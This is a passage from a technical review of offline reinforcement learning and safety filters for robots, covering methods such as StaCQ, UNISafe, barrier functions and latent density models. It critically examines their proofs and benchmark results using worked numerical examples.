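By contrast, Kobanda, Radji and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning*, learn a distance that can differ by direction, since climbing a cliff is harder than descending it. Training sets the distance to 1 for recorded transitions and pushes other pairs of states apart. They also train a classifier to treat points between and beyond recorded states as unreachable unless those points match recorded states. This approach is more likely to treat the wall as impassable, but also more likely to miss the doorway.

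Hepburn and colleagues' own tests show how much false connections can matter. They varied ε on two datasets for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. One contains data from a mediocre policy, and the other adds expert data.

| ε | Mediocre data | Mediocre and expert data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 82.6 | 115.7 |
| 0.05 | 92.6 | 114.2 |
| 0.1 | 92.2 | 116.2 |
| 0.5 | 91.4 | 6.7 |

On the mediocre data, ε = 0.01 was so strict that StaCQ classified only the recorded next states as reachable. It then scored about the same as TD3+BC, a comparable batch-constrained method. Relaxing ε to 0.1 raised the score by about ten points, which is good evidence that unrecorded moves can help. But ε = 0.5 made the policy useless on the dataset with expert data, which Hepburn and colleagues attribute to states that StaCQ wrongly classified as reachable. The same setting did almost no harm on the mediocre data,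 so success on one dataset doesn't show that a tolerance is safe on another. Hepburn and colleagues chose ε by running policies in the simulator, as Kang and colleagues did with their thresholds.

### Benchmark scores

Hepburn and colleagues evaluated StaCQ on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets for simulated robots. D4RL scales scores so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. The locomotion total below covers nine datasets for three robots that must run or hop forwards. The Antmaze total covers six datasets in which a four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze.

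| Method | Main idea | Locomotion | Antmaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | choose among actions like the recorded ones | 602.2 | 114.0 |
| TD3+BC | penalise distance from the recorded action | 677.4 | 163.8 |
| IQL | learn values without evaluating unrecorded actions | 692.6 | 378.0 |
| RAMBO | train inside a pessimistic learned model | 753.1 | 67.0 |
| StaCQ | stay near reachable dataset states | 813.0 | 319.8 |

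In their 2024 preprint, Hepburn and colleagues reported slightly different totals for StaCQ, 813.4 and 309.6.

Part of StaCQ's strong locomotion result comes from tuning. StaCQ used a different weight λ for each robot, while TD3+BC and IQL each used one setting throughout. With a single setting for all locomotion tasks, StaCQ's total falls to 770.7, still well above both. Hepburn and colleagues also gave TD3+BC the same number of value networks as StaCQ and tuned it for each robot, but its total rose only to 690.2. This makes it more plausible that the reachable states account for much of the gain.

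IQL did better in Antmaze, entirely because of the medium and large mazes, where it scored 228.3 in total against StaCQ's 166.0. StaCQ's results there also varied widely between training runs, with a mean of 47.2 and a standard deviation of 27.1 on one medium maze. Hepburn and colleagues suggest that IQL's policy extraction works better when rewards are rare, and note that methods using dynamics models often perform poorly in these mazes. False connections through walls could also explain the gap, but the researchers did not test for them.

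These totals are out of date as a ranking by 2026. The newest baselines from other research groups are from 2022, and StaCQ already scores above 100 on three of the nine locomotion datasets, where the scale leaves little room to distinguish good methods. A good hopper score is also weak evidence that a method estimates values well, because *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes an algorithm that learned surprisingly good behaviour from D4RL's hopper data even when the reward labels were completely wrong. D4RL scores also don't measure how often the policy left the dataset.

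### Constraining states, or states and actions

In the system s' = 2s + a, a state constraint can leave the controller a larger range of states than an LDM does. With data from random actions centred on zero, the LDM could hold the system only between about −0.447 and 0.447, although the dense data covered states from −1 to 1. Under a state constraint, the controller can take the action −s at any state between −1 and 1 and stay there, so the whole interval is control-invariant.

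The gain depends on correctly predicting the effects of rare actions. At s = 1, the holding action −1 is about 55 times rarer than the LDM's threshold allows. If a is a motor command and the motor cannot produce that much force, the state-constrained controller loses control of the system, while the LDM-constrained controller does not use that action.

SCQL also ignores density, unlike an LDM, so a state recorded once counts as much as one recorded a million times. In the corridor example (s' = s + a, with reward a), the data include a single use of action 99, which led from state 3 to state 102. With the dynamics known and γ = 0.99, SCQL jumps directly from state 0 to state 102, earns a reward of 102 and stays there. The LDM constraint sent the controller left, for a loss of 3. SCQL's choice is clearly better if a jump of 102 works as the formula predicts, but the data contain no jump that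 large.

An LDM has the advantage of considering the whole future, which would have exposed the dead end at E. A natural combination would apply the LDM backup to states alone:

G_S(s) = max{−log P_S(s), min over s' of G_S(s')},

where P_S is the density of states and s' must be reachable from s. If we start from −log P_S and the reachability relation is exact, this performs the repeated deletion described above at every density threshold at once. The controller could then use unfamiliar actions while avoiding states from which every continuation leaves the data.

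The minimum selects the continuation with the lowest value, so it will pick up false connections. Suppose every recording on the left of the wall ends in a dead end, while the robot can circulate forever on the right. One false connection through the wall would make G_S low for every left-hand state that leads to it, and the controller would treat those states as safe. A single mistake in the reachability test could undermine the guarantee over a large region. An ordinary LDM is less vulnerable because it requires data to support each connecting action, although errors in a learned G can still undermine it.

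Fujimoto and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2018. They also wanted policies that lead to familiar states, but they gave priority to keeping actions close to the data, because predictions of where other actions lead may be wrong. A compromise would be to accept an unrecorded action only if it is close to actions recorded in nearby states and there is a known limit on how quickly the dynamics can change between them. In the example of s' = 2s + a, such a limit could justify stronger actions than the data contain. It would fail at the wall, because a slightly longer step there can change the result from moving forwards to not moving at all.

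## Filters that treat unfamiliar states as failures

State-constrained learning trains the policy to stay in familiar states. A safety filter instead leaves the policy unchanged and overrides only the actions that would lead to failure. Failure usually means something like a crash, but a designer can also count any state or action unlike the training data as a failure. The methods for avoiding crashes will then find actions that let the system stay within the data forever.

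An LDM can serve as such a filter, with data density as the safety margin. Three later methods measure unfamiliarity in other ways. Two of them work directly from camera images, without being given state variables such as position and speed.

### In-distribution barrier functions

*In-Distribution Barrier Functions* describes a filter trained only on safe demonstrations. It learns a barrier function B(s) that should be positive at familiar states and negative elsewhere. In its simplest form, the rule that limits how fast B may fall is

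dB/dt ≥ −κB(s),

where κ is a positive constant. If κ = 1, B may fall by up to 2 per second where B = 2, by only 0.1 per second where B = 0.1, and not at all where B = 0. A system that obeys the rule at every state therefore never crosses from positive to negative values.

The filter uses a learned dynamics model of the form ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)a. Because the action a enters linearly, finding the closest permitted action is a quadratic program, which is fast to solve. A full decision, including running the neural networks, took less than 5 milliseconds.

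The demonstrations contain no failures, so the researchers had to manufacture examples of unfamiliar states:

1. They trained a behavioural cloning model, which estimates how likely each action is at a given state.
2. At each recorded state they drew random actions and kept the ones that the cloning model rated as unlikely.
3. They used the dynamics model to predict where each of these actions leads one timestep later, and labelled the result unsafe.

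Predicting only one timestep ahead keeps the manufactured states close to the data, where B must change sign. Training then pushes B above a small positive margin at recorded states and below a negative margin at manufactured ones. A third term in the loss encourages the barrier rule to hold for every recorded state-action pair, so that the filter permits as many recorded actions as possible.

For images, an encoder compresses each 64 × 64 picture, together with the previous compressed state and action, into a new compressed state. The researchers trained the encoder and dynamics model to predict compressed states several steps ahead and reconstruct the pictures from them.

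The labelling method can give a familiar state conflicting labels, because an unlikely action can lead to it. In the system s' = 2s + a, with data from the noisy stabilising rule, the usual action at s = 1 is −1.5. The action −2.5 is about 55 times less likely there, but it leads to −0.5, well inside the data. Training raises B at −0.5 because the state is in the data and lowers it because an unlikely action leads there, so whether B ends up high or low depends on which label is more common after weighting. An LDM avoids this conflict by scoring the state and action together.

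The labels also account for only one step ahead. The paper assumes that failure is still avoidable from every recorded state, so most of the foresight has to come from the demonstrator. If failure means leaving the data, this assumption is false for the car whose recordings stop 5 from the wall. At 12 from the wall and speed 4, the car can no longer stop within the data. Barrier training still labels this recorded state safe, whereas the LDM backup would give it a high value.

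The researchers tested the filter on a simulated robot in a room with an obstacle, seen from above, and on a simulated car in a corridor, seen through its own camera. The unfiltered controllers headed straight for a goal or drove straight ahead. The table shows the share of time spent in collision or outside the room over 20 runs per task, using each baseline's best threshold.

| Filter | Robot in a room | Car in a corridor |
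|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 81.0% |
| Disagreement between dynamics models | 42.9% | 78.6% |
| Action likelihood under the cloning model | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| Barrier function | 0.3% | 1.6% |

The barrier function also changed the controller's actions much less than the cloning filter did at that threshold. These differences are large, but the baselines had a poor fallback. Each tried 200 random actions and, if none passed, executed the original action anyway. A strict threshold could therefore switch the filter off when it was needed. But the cloning filter had access to the true state, while the barrier function had only images.

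The paper does not claim to guarantee invariance. Training encourages the barrier conditions only at a finite set of points, so the conditions could fail anywhere between those points.

### UNISafe: disagreement in a learned world model

The second method starts from a world model, a network that compresses images into a latent state z and predicts how z changes after each action. Earlier latent safety filters used a classifier trained to recognise visible failures, such as a toppled stack of blocks, and computed reachability inside the world model. These filters can fail because the world model can be wrong about unfamiliar events. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a car entering a dangerous region absent from the training data. The model predicts that the car will jump out of the region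 to a safe place, so the filter treats entering it as harmless.

Their filter, UNISafe, also counts an unreliable prediction as a failure. If ℓ(z) is the classifier's safety margin, u is the model's uncertainty about the transition that led to z, and ε is the highest acceptable uncertainty, the combined margin is

m = min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}.

It is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or the uncertainty is too high. UNISafe then learns a value V from trajectories imagined by the world model:

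V(z) = (1 − γ)m + γ min{m, max over a of V(z')}.

If the controller's action leads to a low V, a learned fallback policy takes over. The discount matters less here than in the LDM examples. Seo and colleagues used γ = 0.9999 at the end of training. With that value, and a margin of 1 on the way to a lasting failure and −1 at the failure, V is already negative about 6,900 steps before the failure. Their simulated block task took roughly 100 steps.

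Five or ten small networks are trained to predict the next latent state, and each outputs a bell curve. The quantity u is the entropy (spread) of the average of these curves minus the average entropy of the individual curves. If all the networks predict the same wide curve, u is zero even though the outcome is random. If two networks predict narrow curves far apart, u is log 2, or about 0.69. So u measures a lack of knowledge and excludes randomness that the networks agree on.

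It matters that u depends on the transition and not just on the predicted state. In the car example, the predicted state after the jump looks familiar, so checking that state alone would miss the error.

### What conformal calibration bounds

Seo and colleagues set ε with conformal prediction, a statistical method that chooses a threshold from held-out data. For the block task, they had 100 held-out recordings and proceeded as follows:

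1. In each recording, find the level of disagreement that 95% of transitions do not exceed.
2. Sort these 100 levels and use the 96th smallest as ε.

If a new recording comes from the same distribution, there is at least a 95% probability that at least 95% of its transitions have u ≤ ε, which limits false alarms on familiar data.

The guarantee does not limit how many unfamiliar transitions the filter misses. If all five networks were identical copies, their disagreement would always be zero, so ε would be zero and no familiar transition would exceed it. The guarantee would hold, but the filter would miss every unfamiliar transition.

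Raising the calibrated threshold by 0.3 can only reduce false alarms on familiar data, so the guarantee still holds. But in the paper's car simulation, the filter recognised 43% of unsafe states with the raised threshold, down from 95%.

Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only in-distribution data, but they still conclude that transitions above the threshold can be reliably classified as out-of-distribution. That doesn't follow from the guarantee. If a robot makes 1,000 transitions and all are familiar, a 5% false alarm rate produces 50 alarms, all false. An alarm's reliability also depends on how common unfamiliar transitions are and how well disagreement detects them.

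The filter also changes which states the robot visits, so its trajectories no longer come from the distribution behind the calibration data. The fallback policy searches for actions with high values, and the networks may agree on some of these actions by mistake. The LDM's policy has the same problem when it searches for low values of G.

The 5% allowance within each recording is a compromise. A stricter version of the guarantee requires every transition in a recording to pass, but Seo and colleagues found that a few noisy estimates then set the threshold too high, and the filter missed too many unfamiliar transitions.

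### Cars, blocks and Jenga

The first tests used a Dubins car, a model of a vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. Its state has only three variables, so Seo and colleagues could compute the true safe set on a grid and compare the learned filters with it.

In one test, 1,000 safe recordings never entered the forbidden region, so the filter had to infer the region from missing data. UNISafe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe states) was 94%. A version that used the density of latent states and actions scored 93%. In use, however, 97% of runs were safe with UNISafe and only 77% with the density version. The density version mistook 12% of unsafe states for safe ones, against 5% for UNISafe, and a policy that seeks high values may be drawn to such mistakes. (The paper's text says that density filters often mistake safe states for unfamiliar ones,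 but its figures show mostly the opposite error.)

In another test, the car had to avoid a round obstacle, and the dataset contained 1,000 expert recordings and 50 random ones. Counting uncertainty as failure reduced the share of unsafe states mistaken for safe from 30% to 5%. From 181 difficult starting points, it raised the share of safe runs from 63% to 82%. A perfect filter would have kept every run safe, because the researchers chose starting points from which the car could avoid the obstacle. With 1,000 random recordings instead of 50, the filter was equally accurate whether or not it counted uncertainty as failure, so doing so helps most when failures are rare in the data.

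In the obstacle test, open ground outside the training area was unfamiliar but harmless, so Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to turn off the uncertainty penalty there. A filter that works only from images would not have that information.

In the block task, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without making the top one fall. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

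| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Trained only on successful runs | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Known failures and low density | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| Known failures and ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| Known failures and disagreement (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% |

Avoiding known failures and avoiding unfamiliarity each helped somewhat, and combining them helped more. The filter trained only on successes, the purest version of treating unfamiliarity as failure, still failed in 28% of runs. It also had only half as many recordings as the others, which makes the comparison less clear. UNISafe had the most successes, but the variance filter failed slightly less often by leaving 28% of runs unfinished. The paper's text incorrectly says that UNISafe had the fewest failures.

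The low-density filter is the most similar of these to an LDM, and it uses the same type of density estimator as Kang and colleagues. It reduced failures from 30% to 24%, which is some independent evidence that density can be useful in a reachability filter. The four-point gap between it and UNISafe is about twice the sampling error for 1,000 runs, not counting differences between training runs.

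Seo and colleagues also tested whether penalizing uncertainty during policy training could replace the filter. In the block task, a policy trained this way failed in 63% of runs. Adding the UNISafe filter reduced this to 26%, but left a third of runs unfinished.

The final test of UNISafe used a real robot arm playing Jenga and replayed 50 action sequences that had previously made the tower collapse. The tower fell in 8% of replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the filter designed to prevent only recorded types of failure. This is strong evidence that UNISafe can interrupt dangerous actions, but it doesn't show how often a robot would finish the game, because the replayed actions did not adapt to the filter's changes.

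If even the fallback action has too much uncertainty, another version of UNISafe stops the robot and asks for human help. This covers the case where no action passes the filter, which the LDM theory leaves open. Stopping is reasonable for a robot arm, but a fast car or a drone has to pass through other states before it can stop, and those may be unfamiliar too.

### Lyapunov-guided self-alignment

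Han and colleagues use imagined trajectories to choose a prompt, instead of checking each action as it happens. Their agent is a decision transformer, a network that predicts the next action from earlier states and actions. They extended it to predict the next state as well, so it can generate whole trajectories. The prompt is a short sequence placed before the real one, and it changes the agent's behaviour without retraining.

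The method measures familiarity by occupancy, the expected number of visits to a state-action pair, with later visits counting for less. It estimates occupancy under the agent's policy inside its learned model. A pair missing from the dataset could therefore have high occupancy if the policy often visits it in the model. The energy E(s,a) is the negative logarithm of the occupancy, so less familiar pairs have higher energy.

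To choose a prompt, the method proceeds as follows:

1. It imagines five trajectories from the starting state and finds the highest energy in each.
2. It picks the trajectory whose highest energy is lowest, and uses the few steps leading up to that point as a first prompt.
3. It imagines five more trajectories with this prompt and picks the one that most often satisfies a Lyapunov condition at successive steps.
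4. It uses the steps before the highest-energy point of that trajectory as the final prompt.

Han and colleagues base the Lyapunov condition on a version of the LDM for random environments:

G(s,a) ≥ γ × the average of min over a' of G(s',a'),

where the average covers the possible next states s'. They state that a policy that always minimises G cannot leave the set where G ≤ c. As with any discounted LDM, this claim can fail because G may rise slightly at each step.

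Using an average undermines the guarantee even without a discount. Suppose G = 1 now, and the lowest available G at the next state will be 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1. The average is 1, so the condition holds with γ = 1, but if c = 5, the system leaves the set with probability 0.1.

A weaker claim is true if G is never negative and γ = 1. By Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that G ever reaches c is then at most G's starting value divided by c. If G starts at 1, the chance of ever reaching 10 is at most 10%, as in the example. If the system starts at the edge of the set, the bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing. With γ = 0.99, the 10% bound grows to 27% over 100 steps and passes 100% after about 230.

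The function that Han and colleagues define for their own method has a further problem. It is the highest energy along the best trajectory minus the present energy:

G_SAS(s,a) = min over policies of max over t of E(s_t,a_t) − E(s,a).

G_SAS measures how much less familiar the situation has to become, regardless of how unfamiliar it already is, so a low value does not show that the agent is near the data. If every pair on a trajectory has an occupancy of one in a million, G_SAS is zero throughout, just as it would be if every pair were common.

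The left-or-right example shows how this affects the choice of prompt. If the energy is −log P and the trajectory starts from the present pair, as in an LDM, going left has a G_SAS of 3.912 − 1.609 = 2.303, and the only action at L has a G_SAS of zero. This drop counts as progress under the formula, even though the system has moved to its least familiar pair. The code may differ from the printed formula.

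Han and colleagues also bound the probability that the chosen trajectory leaves the set. Their proof assumes that state-action pairs are independent, and its first term bounds the chance that every pair in all the imagined trajectories is too unfamiliar. But a trajectory leaves the set as soon as one pair is too unfamiliar. If each pair has a 10% chance of being too unfamiliar and there are five trajectories of 100 steps, the chance that all 500 pairs are too unfamiliar is 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, whereas the chance that all five trajectories leave the set is about 0.99987. The bound also concerns imagined trajectories, which may differ from what happens in the real environment.

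The experimental results are modest but positive. Han and colleagues measured cost as a fraction of the allowed limit on 12 navigation and pushing tasks with hazards, so a value below 1 is acceptable. The averages below come from their per-task results.

| Prompt | Average cost |
|---|---|
| None | 1.24 |
| Random imagined trajectory | 1.13 |
| Trajectory with the highest peak energy | 1.17 |
| Self-alignment | 1.03 |

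A random prompt produced more than half of the improvement, and even prompting with the least familiar trajectory was better than using no prompt. Much of the benefit seems to come from having a prompt at all, although the selection method also helps. For an agent trained on cost information, self-alignment reduced the average cost from 1.18 to 0.90 and left the reward almost unchanged.

Although average cost fell, most runs still failed to avoid hazards, and the share with any cost dropped only from 89% to 87% on average. In simulated walking tasks without hazards, falls became less common in several cases, such as a drop from 20% to 10% for a humanoid robot trained on expert data. Han and colleagues suggest that the method works without cost information because expert demonstrations concentrate in safe regions, so it depends on having such data.

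### Proofs, measurements and related methods

The table compares the three methods with the LDM. The fourth column omits results that assume an exact barrier function or world model, but includes the LDM's exact theorem because it is the LDM's main claim.

| Method | Measure of unfamiliarity | Dynamics used | What is proved | What is only measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDM | density of the state-action pair | known when exact, recorded transitions when learned | an exact LDM allows the system to stay above a chosen density forever | failures and reward with a learned LDM |
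| In-distribution barrier function | unlikely actions, followed for one predicted step | learned from compressed images | no invariance for the learned function | time in collision and size of interventions |
| UNISafe | disagreement about the next latent state | learned world model | a limit on false alarms for familiar recordings | accuracy of the safe set, failures and unfinished runs |
| Self-alignment | occupancy under the agent's imagined behaviour | learned inside the transformer | a bound on all sampled pairs being unfamiliar | cost, reward and failures |

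*Latent Policy Barrier* (Sun and Song, 2025) is inspired by barrier functions but does not compute an invariant set. It measures the distance from the current latent state to the nearest one in a set of expert demonstrations. When this distance exceeds a threshold, the method uses a learned dynamics model to steer the policy's next actions back towards the expert data. By then the robot may already be unable to recover, like Kang's drone one step from the tree.

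The method still improved success rates on all five simulated benchmarks, for instance from 68% to 85% on the Transport task. Retraining the policy with its own successful runs raised the rate to 79%, so some of the benefit could come from extra experience. Sun and Song trained the dynamics model on new runs in the evaluation environment, which strictly offline learning would not allow.

Zhuang, Wu and Boulet (2026), in *Geometric Control of Out-of-Distribution Shift in Safe Offline RL*, limit how far training can shift the policy's distribution of actions, and use reachability to favour actions from which the system can remain safe. They derive upper bounds on the shift, including one in total variation. Departures can still accumulate over a run even when the shift at each decision is limited. If the policy's actions can differ from the recorded behaviour by 0.01 in total variation at every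 step, up to 63% of 100-step runs could include a departure.

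## What the environment and the data must be like

Even with unlimited data and perfect fitting, an LDM's guarantee depends on assumptions about the system, such as deterministic dynamics and a suitable starting state. Its usefulness also depends on what the recordings contain and what a high density means.

### Random disturbances

The proof that I_c is control-invariant follows the system from one state-action pair to the next through s' = f(s,a), so it requires each action to have a single, known result. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) describes a simple system where noise violates this requirement. The next state is the chosen action plus a random draw from the standard normal distribution, and the aim is to stay between −1 and 1. Even with the best action, which is always 0, the state lands outside that range 32% of the time, and the chance of staying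 inside for ten steps is about 2%.

Much smaller risks also add up. If the chance of leaving is 0.1% at each step, the chance of staying for 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. For 10,000 steps it is about 0.005%. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) notes that a system with unbounded disturbances will eventually leave any bounded set with probability 1. (This assumes that the noise does not fade away somewhere, as it would if it were proportional to the state and the state reached zero.)

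LDM training can hide these risks because least-squares fitting makes G learn the average of its targets, and a bad outcome that happens one time in a thousand barely changes that average.

If the disturbances are bounded, the controller can prepare for the worst one. Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, define a robust control-invariant set as one where some control keeps the system inside whatever the disturbance does. The corresponding LDM equation would be

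G(s,a) = max{−log P(s,a), max over d of min over a' of G(f(s,a,d), a')},

where d is the disturbance. The maximum over d comes first because the controller sees where the disturbance has taken it before choosing a'.

This protection makes the set smaller. In the system s' = 2s + a, with actions between −1 and 1, the invariant interval runs from −1 to 1. A disturbance of up to 0.2 shrinks it to −0.8 to 0.8, and if the disturbance can exceed 0.5, no invariant interval remains. The user must also know the bound on d, and the largest disturbance in a dataset may not be the largest possible.

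For unbounded noise, a more realistic aim is to limit the probability of leaving within K steps. Suppose a safety margin starts at 5, can never exceed 10, and does not shrink on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever becomes negative is then at most 50%. Cosner and colleagues derive a tighter bound for cases where no step takes the margin far below its expected value. If that shortfall is at most 1 and the standard deviation of each step is at most 0.1, their bound over 100 steps is 0.3%. Gaussian noise generally violates the limit on the shortfall, because a single draw can be arbitrarily large. The definition of a probabilistic invariant set includes a finite horizon and an allowed failure probability. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) estimate such sets from data in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*.

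### Hidden variables

The theorem also assumes that the controller observes the full state. The glucose experiment probably violated this assumption. Its state contained only the current glucose level and caloric intake, so it omitted any insulin still acting from an earlier dose.

Kang and colleagues extend their error bound to partial observation in Proposition E.1. If the controller sees only an observation o, they define f_obs(o,a) as the average next observation over all the hidden states that o could represent. The bound is

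‖Ĝ_K − Ĝ*‖_P ≤ R ε_obs/(1 − γ) + γᴷ‖E − Ĝ*‖_∞.

It has the same form as Proposition 8.2, including the faulty constant R, but ε_obs contains an extra term. This term is the average gap between the backup computed at the average next observation and the average of the backups computed at the recorded next observations.

Here Ĝ* is the discounted LDM of the averaged system, so the result concerns expected transitions, which may never occur. For example, suppose pushing a robot moves it to position +1 or −1 with equal probability, depending on which way it is leaning, which the controller cannot see. The push has probability 0.06 in the data, and the only recorded actions at +1 and −1 have probability 0.03 each. Position 0 is common because of other recordings, and the robot can stay there with an action of probability 0.2.

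The average next position is 0, so the averaged system's LDM (ignoring the discount) has a value of 2.813 and permits the push at a threshold of c = 0.05. In reality, every push takes the robot to a position where the density is only 0.03.

Training on the recorded transitions gives a better answer here. It averages the values at +1 and −1, both 3.507, and so rejects the push. Under Proposition E.1, this is an error because the proposition's target is 2.813.

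Kang and colleagues state that, for smooth functions, ε_obs shrinks as the dataset grows, but the extra term generally doesn't. For example, if the value of an observation o is o² and the next observation is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the average value is 1 but the value of the average observation is 0, however many recordings there are.

They also point out that including past observations narrows down the possible hidden states, which is a better remedy. For example, a glucose controller could include the insulin doses of the last few hours in its state. But each extra variable spreads the same recordings over a larger space.

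### Worn brakes and heavier loads

An LDM describes the system that produced the data, and that system may change. The car in the earlier example needs a distance of v²/2 to stop, and the data contain no states within 5 of the wall. If the car brakes as hard as it can from 14 away at speed 4, it stops 6 from the wall, so an exact LDM can permit that action.

Suppose the brakes wear until they produce half as much force. The dataset hasn't changed, so P and G haven't either, and the LDM still permits the action. But the car needs a distance of 16 to stop. It enters the strip without data at a speed of 2.6 and hits the wall at 1.4. Doubling the car's mass would have the same effect.

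Policies learned offline can be very sensitive to such changes. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) tested two earlier methods, IGDF and OTDF, under mild changes to the robot's kinematics (how its parts can move), and both lost more than half their performance. The paper's own method lost 19% under those changes and 42% under mild changes to the robot's body, a kind of change missing from its training data. None of these methods uses an LDM, so the figures show only how much a change in dynamics can reduce performance.

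One remedy is to make the certificate depend on the conditions. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, note that a certificate computed for a road with good grip can overestimate the set of recoverable states on a slippery one. They therefore trained a single safety function that takes the friction coefficient as an input. In simulation, it kept a car within the boundaries of 11 tracks not used in training, at all the friction levels tested. Its intervention rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the rates for functions trained specifically for each track. *Bridging Adaptivity and Safety* (2025) similarly makes its safety function depend on a walking robot's load, friction and centre of mass.

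This works only if the filter receives a reasonable estimate of the friction. Sahin and colleagues also had a vehicle model in which they could vary the friction during training, and a dataset recorded entirely on dry roads can't replace such a model.

Tonkens and colleagues instead update the safety function while the robot is running, starting from the old one. They tested this on ground vehicles and quadcopters that encountered new obstacles or wind. Their method needs a model of the changed system and a bound on the disturbance, neither of which comes with an offline dataset.

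Detecting a change is easier than correcting for it. The car with worn brakes slows down half as quickly as its model predicts, which is obvious the first time it brakes. If it first brakes at a distance of 14 from the wall, that is too late, so someone should test the brakes before the car sets off.

### Starting in the wrong place

The theorem applies only if the system starts with a state-action pair in I_c. Starting in a familiar state does not ensure this. On the ring-shaped dataset of Kang and colleagues, the policy that always minimises G stayed within the data when it started from one familiar state but left it when it started from another.

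Such starts can be common. With the zero-centred data for s' = 2s + a and the earlier threshold of 0.234, the dense range runs from −1 to 1, but the system can stay within it only from states between −0.447 and 0.447. If starting states are spread evenly over the dense range, 55% of them fall outside that smaller interval. From 0.6, for example, the strongest permitted action is −0.4, which takes the state to 0.8. From there the strongest is −0.3, which takes it to 1.3, outside the data.

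The remedy is to check, before handing over control, whether some action at the starting state has G(s₀,a) ≤ −log c. If none does, the user can choose a different start or accept a lower density threshold c. From a starting state of 0.6, the best option is to hold the state still with an action of −0.6, which has a density of 0.105. The guarantee therefore holds from this start if c is 0.105 or lower.

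A disturbance can create the same problem halfway through a task. If a gust of wind pushes a drone out of I_c, the drone is in effect starting again from a state the theorem doesn't cover. Seo and colleagues list a safe, familiar start and no unknown disturbances among the assumptions of UNISafe.

### When the recording stops

An infinite-horizon guarantee requires data on how to continue. As in state-constrained learning, the last state of a recording has no recorded action, so the learner must assign it some value.

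Suppose a recording ends after five pairs, each with probability 0.1. With c = 0.05, the threshold on G is 2.996. The undiscounted backup sets the value at the start of the recording to either the value at the last state or 2.303, which is −log P for each pair, whichever is larger.

| How the learner treats the last state | Value of all five pairs | Permitted at c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| A failure | infinite | none |
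| A place where the system can safely stay | 2.303 | all five |
| An interruption, with a network estimate of 1 | 2.303 | all five |
| An interruption, with a network estimate of 4 | 4 | none |

How to treat the last state of a recording depends on why the recording stopped. If the robot fell over, the state is a failure. If the robot reached its goal and can stand there, it is reasonable to have the state loop back to itself. If a timer ran out, the task would have continued, and the learner has to estimate what would have happened next. That estimate is fairly safe if other recordings pass through the same region, but at the edge of the data it is a guess.

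The corridor example used against fixed-horizon planning depends on its dataset representing the end of the game on the left as an action that keeps the player in place. If the recordings had stopped there instead, the left side would have no continuation in the data either. An exact LDM would then reject the walk to the left at every threshold, and at a low enough threshold the controller would go right, into the sparse data it was supposed to avoid.

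*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* handles the ends of recordings more carefully. Its method starts with all currently safe states and removes states in each round, so that round k should leave those from which the system can stay safe for k steps. Each recorded transition provides a label, which is 0 if the transition ends in a physical failure. If a time limit ends the recording, the label depends on whether the last state was still in the set after the previous round.

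The method also protects a state in round k if at least k safe transitions followed it in the recording. This matters because a wrongly removed state never returns, and removing it can cause other states to be removed. In tests on eight simulated tasks, leaving out the protection increased the average safety cost and reduced the reward. But states near the end of a recording lose the protection early. In a safe recording of 64 steps, the first state is protected through round 64, but a state four steps from the end is protected only through round 4. After that, whether the state is removed depends on a network's estimate.

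### When dense data still give a wrong model

Staying where the data are dense is useful only if the model is accurate there. Corollary 8.6 of Kang and colleagues, the over-optimism bound that became negative for an accurate model, makes this connection by assuming that the error in predicted reward is at most ε_r/√P(s,a) for any next action. Let Ĵ be the discounted reward that the controller plans to receive over T steps, and J the reward that it does receive. If Ĝ(s₀,a₀) ≤ −log c, the corollary states that some sequence of later actions satisfies

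|Ĵ − J| ≤ (1 + ε_p + 2 log ε_r)(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) + T[log(1/c) + R ε_ls exp(ε_p)/(c(1 − γ))],

provided that

c ≥ [(1 − γ) + R ε_ls exp(ε_p)] / [(1 − γ^(T−1)(ε_p + 2 log ε_r))(1 − γ)].

The condition on c is hard to meet. With ε_r = 0.01, γ = 0.99, T = 100 and no other errors, c must be at least 0.227, and at most four discrete state-action pairs can have a probability that high.

The assumption about 1/√P is reasonable for random error. A dataset of N transitions contains about N × P(s,a) copies of a state-action pair, and the random error in an average of n noisy measurements is proportional to 1/√n. A pair that is 100 times as common therefore has a tenth of the random error. But more copies don't correct a model that has the wrong form.

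Suppose a ball starts between −1 and 1 on a ridge whose top is at 0. It rolls to −1 if it starts to the left of 0, and to 1 otherwise. The recorded starting positions are spread evenly, so the density is 0.5 everywhere. The straight line that best fits these data predicts that a ball starting at s ends at 1.5s. From s = 0.01 it predicts 0.015, but the ball rolls to 1. More recordings would not change this. A neural network could fit the jump much more closely, but a smooth one would still be wrong very near 0. Collisions and footsteps create similar jumps in a robot's dynamics.

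UNISafe uses disagreement between models instead of density, but that would not help here either, because several straight lines fitted to these data would all agree. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their world model can be wrong even about familiar transitions. The problem at the ridge would show up as errors on held-out recordings, so it makes sense to check whether a model's error falls as density rises before relying on a density constraint. Even where the model is accurate, familiar transitions may be unsafe, since the data may contain failures.

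### Density depends on the coordinates

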